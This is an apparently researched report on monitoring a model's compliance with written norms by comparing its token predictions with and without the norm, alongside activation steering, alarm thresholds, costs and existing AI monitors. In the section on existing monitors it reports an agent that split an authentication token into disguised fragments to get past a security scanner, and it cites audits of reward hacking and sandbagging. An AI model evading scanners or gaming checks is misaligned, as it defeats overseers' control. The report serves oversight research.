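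Because Δ is a difference of probabilities rather than log-probabilities, this formula barely changes the weights of very rare tokens. The odd token in the door example has a Δ of about 0.001, so even λ = 50 raises its weight by only 5%. An overseer could use the method to see what kind of continuation a norm makes more likely. If "approach" is flagged, a few exaggerated continuations might show whether that is a refusal or merely a synonym.

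The log-ratio score that Liu and colleagues used in 2024 to compare responses under a strict prompt p_+ and a permissive prompt p_− rests on the same contrast. For two responses a_1 and a_2 to a request q, it is

R = log [π(a_1 | p_+, q) / π(a_1 | p_−, q)] − log [π(a_2 | p_+, q) / π(a_2 | p_−, q)],

where π is the model's probability for the whole response. A positive score means that a_1 should be the less harmful one. How often it was right depended on who had written the responses:

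| Model | Own responses: agrees with GPT-4 | Own responses: agrees with people | Others' responses: agrees with GPT-4 | Others' responses: agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.4% | 79.4% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.6% | 80.4% | 54.4% | 53.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the score was nearly useless on text from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest that such texts differ in many ways besides harmlessness, and that the two prompts also affect the probabilities of those other features.

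The good results may partly reflect how the researchers produced the pairs. The model wrote one response under the strict prompt and the other under the permissive one, so the score may have reflected which prompt produced which response. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's preferences also agreed with the score when the model wrote both responses under the same prompt.

An overseer who scores a model's default answers is in the more favourable position because the model wrote the text itself, but is closer to the unfavourable position when scoring passages that the model copied from a web page or received from another model.

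### Steering the activations

Researchers can also push a model from the inside. Activation steering changes the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector to them. Che and Wu did this in Qwen2.5-7B with directions for the value conflicts that their probes read. At the twelfth layer, they replaced each activation h with

h + (c − uᵀh)u,

where u is the direction, with length 1, and uᵀh is how far h already extends along it. The step sets that extent to the same value c at every token of the request and the answer. If it was 4 and c is 30, the step adds 26 along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The dose is c as a fraction of an activation's typical length.

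The prompts stated no priority between the values. The researchers compared answers at a dose of +0.30 with answers at −0.30, using the judge's margin, which runs from −100 to 100 depending on which value a response favours. Over eight pairs of values, the average swing was 59.0 points for directions fitted to the pair itself, 42.8 for directions composed from other pairs' labels, and 3.2 for random directions. The composed directions moved every pair the intended way, so a direction can shift the trade-off between two values even when it was built without that pair's labels.

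Che and Wu used one random direction per pair, and some of these also moved the margin a good deal, which the average across pairs hides. Comparing a steering result with a single random direction is therefore risky, and the effect on any one pair is less certain than the average effect.

The directions were also less specific than their labels. When Che and Wu applied each pair's direction to the other pairs, it moved the margin by more than 10 points in 86% of the 90 combinations. A single axis shared by all the pairs produced an average swing of 52.1 points, about the same as the 50.4 points from each pair's own direction. A direction labelled "privacy over autonomy" may therefore be largely a general tendency to hold back, much like the extra refusals on OffTopicEval.

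Stronger doses made the answers less coherent. The judge rated coherence at 91 out of 100 without steering and about 84 at a dose of +0.30, compared with 88 for random directions. The fitted direction for harmlessness against autonomy lowered coherence to 68. The researchers tried doses up to 0.45 but report only those up to 0.40, where average coherence was at least 78. They chose this limit after seeing the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which steers other models along directions for recognising a test, reports that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some strengths and layers.

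Poor coherence can look like a change in values, because garbled instructions for removing a wasp nest are both less helpful and less dangerous. Che and Wu checked for this by keeping only responses with a coherence of at least 85. Negative doses still lowered the margin by 16 to 24 points, while random directions changed it by less than 6. Garbling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, although steering influences which responses pass the filter.

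### Does steering do what a prompt does?

A norm in the context also changes the model's activations, so one can measure the change directly and compare it with steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model write a response under an instruction, such as to flatter the user. They then ran the same response through the model without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. This is like comparing two predictions on a shared prefix, but it uses activations from several layers before the output.

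The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, but ordinary steering applies the same change at every token. At the steered layer, the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. Later layers partly corrected this, bringing the steered activations closer to the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were.

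Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a replacement that estimates how hard to push at each token from that token's ordinary activation. They scored how strongly Llama-3.2-3B's answers showed a requested trait, comparing the methods at the coherence that prompting achieved. Constant steering at one layer, with a direction taken from average differences, scored 28.9. The replacement scored 66.8 at one layer and 92.5 at all layers, compared with 91.5 for prompting.

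This gives an overseer reason to look for a norm's effect at particular words, since the effect is uneven. It also suggests that the default run alone contains information about where an instruction would act, because the replacement never sees the instruction. However, the training used responses written under the instruction, and default answers that break a norm may look different.

In the later layers, the replacement matched the original instruction's effect more closely than paraphrases of that instruction did. Two wordings of the same norm can therefore have clearly different effects inside the model even if both work. For some of IFEval's formatting instructions, pushing along a single direction couldn't reproduce the prompt's effect at all, and prompting usually remained the better method for them.

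Steering also works better for some kinds of behaviour than others. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.8 on personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting it. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. According to the paper, this is because steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge. A norm such as "be cautious" resembles a personality trait, whereas a refund policy with a 30-day limit supplies a fact. Failing to steer a model towards that policy would therefore be weak evidence about whether the difference between its predictions with and without the policy reflects the policy.

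*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that how well a direction works depends heavily on which activations it is built from. The best directions came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour, and the mere presence of the behaviour in the text did not explain success. A direction built from activations on the words of a norm might therefore work poorly, and its failure wouldn't show that the norm has no effect.

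Theoretical work disagrees, at first sight, about whether steering and prompting are the same thing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat both as changing the model's belief that some concept c, such as a selfish persona, applies to the conversation x:

log [p(c | x) / p(not c | x)] = log [p(c) / p(not c)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | not c)].

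Steering changes the first term on the right, the prior odds, and examples in the context change the second, the evidence, so the two effects should add together. A model built on this idea predicted how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to give persona-matching answers to yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. The context contained up to 128 examples and no written norms, so the result may not hold for a rule stated once.

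If it does, the same push can produce very different divergences. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, and KL(p_0‖p_N) is then 0.43 nats. The same addition raises a probability of 2% to only 13%, and the divergence is 0.08 nats. A norm could therefore be pushing just as hard on a word where the monitor shows almost no divergence, because the word was so unlikely by default.

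*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. A model accepts a limited number of prompts, and each leads to particular activations, which are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector moves an activation off its point, and it almost never lands on another.

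Even a push too small to affect any answer would fail the test of exact equality. The experiments are more informative about how far steered activations lie from those a prompt can produce. In three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, an algorithm recovered prompts perfectly from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The closest prompt it could find was usually the original, which produced ordinary behaviour. Mishra and colleagues conclude that there may be no prompt that produces a given steered behaviour.

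In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that changing the representation of one existing token, with the rest of the context fixed, can exactly reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on the output of an attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier text. This is compatible with the proof above, though it looks like the opposite, because it concerns a single component at a single step rather than the whole activation. The match also worsens as the model moves on to other tokens, and a longer prompt makes it harder to maintain.

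Zhu and Zhu also steered models at only the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less damage to general ability. In one case the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Steering at that one token could even affect how a model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. Their experiments don't show whether the effect persists through a changed internal state or through the words already written. If it persists through the words, a monitor may detect only a single high divergence at the start of an answer.

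### What a successful push proves

Successful steering shows that the direction can change behaviour but, as with probes, not that the unsteered model was using it. Che and Wu's step overrides the activation's original value, so it can't show whether that value mattered. One could test this by holding the value at its average for every request. If the model had been using the direction, the way its answers settle the conflict should then vary less between requests.

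Amplifying the difference between two predictions has a similar limitation. The gains on IFEval show that the difference partly reflects the norm on average, over thousands of tokens, but not that it does so at the particular token a monitor has flagged. An overseer could check that token by replacing it with the one the norm-conditioned copy prefers, letting the default model continue, and seeing whether the answer now complies. If it does, then at least the answer could still have complied when the model reached that token.

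Even then, the original answer may not have violated the norm. With enough amplification, Llama-3.1-8B refused medical questions that its role required it to answer. Many of those refusals could have begun with a single changed word, and a monitor might well have flagged the word it replaced, even though the default answer was correct.

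## What it would take to run the comparison as a monitor

To monitor a model's everyday output, an overseer would have to turn the differences between its predictions into a decision about each response. The procedure could look like this:

1. Choose a norm, and save the model's default predictions as it writes each response.
2. Feed the finished response to the same model with the norm in front, and record its predictions at every token.
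3. Repeat this with control texts in place of the norm, and subtract their typical effect from the norm's.
4. Combine the token scores into one score for the response.
5. If that score exceeds a threshold, send the passage around the highest-scoring tokens to a reviewer, who may be a person or another model.

### From token scores to an alarm

Suppose a norm makes one answer slightly stiffer throughout, adding 0.02 nats to the score at each of its 1,000 tokens. In another answer of the same length, the norm affects only the three tokens that reveal a customer's address, by 4 nats each. The stiff answer totals 20 nats and the other 12, so a sum or an average would rank the harmless answer as worse. Ranking by the highest token score in each answer correctly puts the one that reveals the address first.

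A long response has more chances to contain an extreme score. If each token of a compliant response had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a response of 100 tokens would set off a false alarm 1% of the time. The figure would be 9.5% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 10,000. The overseer therefore has to set the threshold for whole responses, and probably has to set it higher for long ones.

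Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a way to choose it. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as a safety score crosses a fixed threshold, which they set using labelled responses. For divergence, the overseer would take n responses known to comply and lower the threshold as far as possible while keeping

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where k is the number of those responses that set off an alarm and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 199 compliant responses and a limit of 5%, at most nine may set off an alarm. With fewer than 19 responses, no threshold qualifies. The expected false-alarm rate on new responses is then at most ε, provided they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A new group of users or a retrained model could break that condition.

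Setting a limit on false alarms requires only compliant examples, which are usually plentiful, but measuring how many violations the monitor catches requires labelled violations.

Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold does not account for any trend in the scores over a response. This matters more for a norm, because its effect is often strongest in the opening words and may fade later. A threshold low enough to catch a violation at the 500th token could flag the first word of almost every answer. Separate thresholds for early and late tokens would help, but setting them would require more labelled responses.

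### What the second pass costs

The norm-conditioned copy only has to score a response that already exists, so it can process all the tokens at once, which costs much less than writing them one after another. As a rough indication of the difference, *GPT-5.6 The System Card* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

Published constitutions are long. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) puts OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rulebook for its models, at about 28,000 words. A constitution of 30,000 words is roughly 40,000 tokens. If requests average 500 tokens and answers 1,000, then writing 10,000 answers costs $325 at these prices, and scoring them again costs:

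| Norm in the second pass | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| A rule of 50 tokens | $78 | $75 |
| A constitution of 40,000 tokens | $2,075 | $275 |

Caching means storing the model's internal results for the norm and reusing them for every response. This works only if the norm comes first in the context, because a token's internal results depend on the text before it. The results for the request and the answer depend on the norm, so the model must process both from scratch each time. The last column assumes that stored tokens cost a tenth of the usual price.

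For a short rule, the second pass adds about 25% to the cost of generating the answers. For a constitution, it adds about 85% with caching and multiplies the cost several times without it. These figures are based on list prices, so a developer's own costs will differ, but the proportions are a reasonable guide.

Scoring answers with the controls can cost far more than scoring them with the norm. Scoring every answer against 32 control texts as long as the constitution would cost about $8,800, even with caching. An overseer could run the controls only on answers that score high with the norm, which would cut the cost to about $880 if those were a tenth of the answers.

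A more serious difficulty is that the same money would pay for a language-model judge. The judge would read the same norm, request and answer, then write a short verdict on whether the answer breaks the norm. It could also be a smaller model, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs $1 per million input tokens, a fifth of Sol's price. The comparison can't save money this way, because the norm-conditioned copy must be the same model as the default. The comparison is therefore worth running only if it finds violations that the judge misses or locates violations more precisely than the judge does.

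Stopping a harmful answer before it is complete would take even more compute, because the copy given the norm would have to score each token as it is written. Scoring the answer in blocks of, say, 50 tokens would be a compromise, but the user could then see up to 50 tokens before the monitor raised an alarm.

### How many of the alarms would be right

When violations are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is good. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 responses violate the norm, and that the monitor catches 80% of violations but also flags 5% of compliant responses. It flags 80 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 compliant responses. Of the 575 flags, only 14% are right. The result depends heavily on how common violations are:

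| Responses that violate the norm | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

A person who spent five minutes on each of the 575 flags would need 48 hours, and would spend 41 of those hours on compliant responses. If 1% of responses violate the norm, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half the flags to be correct.

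The figures of 80% and 5% are illustrative, but they are close to what strong AI auditors achieve on a difficult task. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested language models on records of AI agents at work, which people at the evaluator METR had labelled for misconduct. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and around 80% of sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). A score built from token predictions may well do worse, because these auditors could use the agent's whole record and knew what kind of misconduct to look for.

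If a second AI reviewer with the same error rates checked the 575 flags, and its mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's, it would confirm the flags on 64 violations and 25 compliant responses. This would raise the share of correct flags to 72%, although 36 of the 100 violations would have been missed. But the mistakes would probably be related. If a norm-conditioned copy wrongly flags a good answer about circus elephants, a judge with the same constitution may flag it for the same reason.

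Reviewers can also be unreliable in ways that are hard to notice. Hall and Thompson describe how METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis to investigate a security incident involving about 1,300 agent transcripts. METR warned that its analysis agents may have made errors it hadn't caught, and that one model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are much better suited to estimating how common misconduct is than to catching every case. An overseer could try the same with divergence, by correcting the share of flagged responses for the known error rates:

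violation rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, the estimate is (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), which gives the correct 1%. If the false-alarm rate had risen to 6% without the overseer knowing, the monitor would flag 6.74% of responses and the estimate would be 2.3%. For rare violations, it is safer to have people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses.

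### Token probabilities as a warning signal

Schirmer and colleagues ran the closest test of token probabilities as an alarm. Mistral-7B wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark and got 26% of them right. To catch the wrong solutions, the researchers tried both the score of a separate model trained to check mathematical steps and the lowest log-probability Mistral gave any token in a step. With the limit on false alarms near 30%, the separate model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while the log-probabilities caught only about half. Flagging solutions at random would have caught about 30%. Measures that used the whole probability distribution over tokens did no better than the log-probability of the written token.

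Mistral ran once, with no norm to apply, so this test did not compare predictions with and without one. The signal measured only how unlikely Mistral's own words were, and a word can be unlikely merely because there are many good ways to continue. A norm comparison might do better, because a word that is equally unlikely in both runs has a log-ratio of zero, which removes much of that uncertainty. But the researchers tested log-probabilities because they take almost no extra computation, whereas a separate checking model requires a second pass. The norm comparison also requires a second pass, so it has to match the checking model's 90%.

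Training can extract much more from the same kind of data. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a guardrail, a separate model that screens another model's output. It receives the user's request and the 50 most likely tokens at each step of the answer so far. The researchers stopped a model 5 to 15 tokens into an answer, had it finish the answer 16 times from that point, and trained ProbGuard to predict the share of completed answers that were unsafe. After ten tokens, ProbGuard could stop enough unsafe answers to keep the success rate of six kinds of attack at or below 1%.

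That figure comes from harmful requests alone, so a guardrail that stopped every answer would match it. ProbGuard also has the request as an input, so some of its success may come from recognising a harmful request rather than from the probabilities. The 16 completions are still a good way to test a norm comparison, because they give an estimate of how likely the default model is to break the rule from a given point, with a standard error of at most 12.5 percentage points. A researcher could check whether the divergence is high at the points where that risk jumps, and could also test whether ProbGuard improves with the norm-conditioned predictions as a further input.

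Whoever runs a monitor must also know whether high or low values of its signal indicate a problem. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Describing every token takes a lot of compute, so they tested 13 signals for choosing the tokens whose descriptions would mention a threat, such as an attack hidden in the prompt or a lie. One signal was the KL divergence between a model's predictions at one token and at the token before. On a set of attacks called Tensor Trust, the relevant tokens tended to have higher divergence (AUROC 0.60 to 0.65). On a set of lies, they tended to have lower divergence (AUROC 0.38 to 0.40), so an auditor who carried the rule over from attacks to lies would have done worse than by choosing tokens at random.

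Stating a norm that forbids a word should make that word less likely, but stating a ban on commas may make commas more likely. The overseer should therefore check the direction of the effect on labelled examples of each kind of violation.

Torrielli and colleagues included a baseline that used only a token's position in the conversation and whether the token belonged to the user, the model or the chat format. It didn't require running the model, yet it beat the best of the 13 signals in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. No signal based on the model's predictions was the best in any combination. A norm comparison should have to beat a rule that flags the first ten tokens of every answer, because the largest differences often fall there.

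### Where it could fit among existing monitors

Developers already monitor their models in other ways. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that begins with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what these layers find. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes first in their systems for stopping misuse, then pass suspicious cases to a language model.

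Probes suit the first layer because they reuse activations the model already computes. A norm comparison needs another run of the whole model, so it would fit better after the probes. If the probes flagged 5% of the traffic, scoring that 5% against a cached constitution would add only about 4% to the compute needed to write all the answers. The comparison could then show the reviewer which words to check. If the overseer masked one clause of the constitution at a time, the comparison could also show which clause those words might conflict with. It would still miss any violations that the probes had not flagged.

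False alarms in a live system can block legitimate requests. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. The company accepts that this can inconvenience legitimate users and lets them retry on a less capable model.

Any score based on single tokens could also miss a violation spread across a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, a kind of digital password, the agent split the token into two disguised fragments and put them together later. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so stating a rule against evading security controls might have changed the agent's predictions very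 little at either fragment, especially after thousands of tokens of earlier work.

However, the agent also stated in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner, and divergence might have been highest at that sentence. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it so the user can decide whether to continue. A norm comparison could give such a monitor passages to examine, but someone would still have to judge the steps as a whole.

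The comparison seems more promising for research on a model than for supervising live traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. A developer about to revise a rule could score stored responses under the new wording and read those where the prediction shifts most, whereas a probe would first need labelled violations of the new rule. No user is waiting for these answers, so false alarms waste only the researchers' time.

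### Access and labels

The comparison requires the probabilities a model assigns to a text it is given, because the model with the norm has to score an answer generated without it. Developers have these probabilities for their own models, and anyone can compute them for a model with published weights. An outside auditor cannot run the comparison if the provider returns only text, or only text and the probabilities of the tokens the model generates.

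Even a list of the 50 most likely tokens, which is all ProbGuard needs, would omit some words the comparison needs. If the norm makes "Sure" so unlikely that it drops off the list, the auditor knows only that its probability is below the lowest one listed. The monitor would then underestimate the divergence for the words that the norm most strongly rules out.

Labels are easier to find, because several audits have tested models against published constitutions. *SpecEval* (2025) had models judge responses against the statements in developers' documents. It covered 16 models from six developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish the weights of many of their models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI also provides a set of test prompts for its Model Spec.

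*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197, and uses an auditing agent to invent difficult conversations for each. On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. The lower rate makes a monitor harder to test, because with one conversation per statement, 2.0% is only about four violations. A monitor that caught three of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Outsiders also can't get the probabilities from Claude that the comparison needs, so they would have to repeat the audit on a model with published weights.

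The most suitable labels come from a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview. *Constitutional Adherence* describes how an investigator model works from 40 areas in which the constitution calls for something different from what a generic, well-behaved model would do. The investigator builds situations that force a choice between the two, so any norm conflicts in the model should appear there. Each conversation is then scored from −3 (clear violation) to +3 (full alignment). Because the scores cover whole conversations, people would still have to mark the words at which each violation begins.

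The constitution may also have shaped the model's default already. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models to reason over the Model Spec before they answer. Stating the norm again might then change little, as after OPSA, so testing the monitor only on rules the model was trained on could make it look worse than it would on a new rule.

Most of these audits rely on a language model to apply the constitution, which can make the monitor look more accurate than it is. If the judge is the same model as the norm-conditioned copy, both may apply a clause too strictly in the same places. The divergence would then match the labels and the AUROC would be high, even where the default answers were fine. People should therefore label at least part of the test set, including some harmless answers with high divergence.
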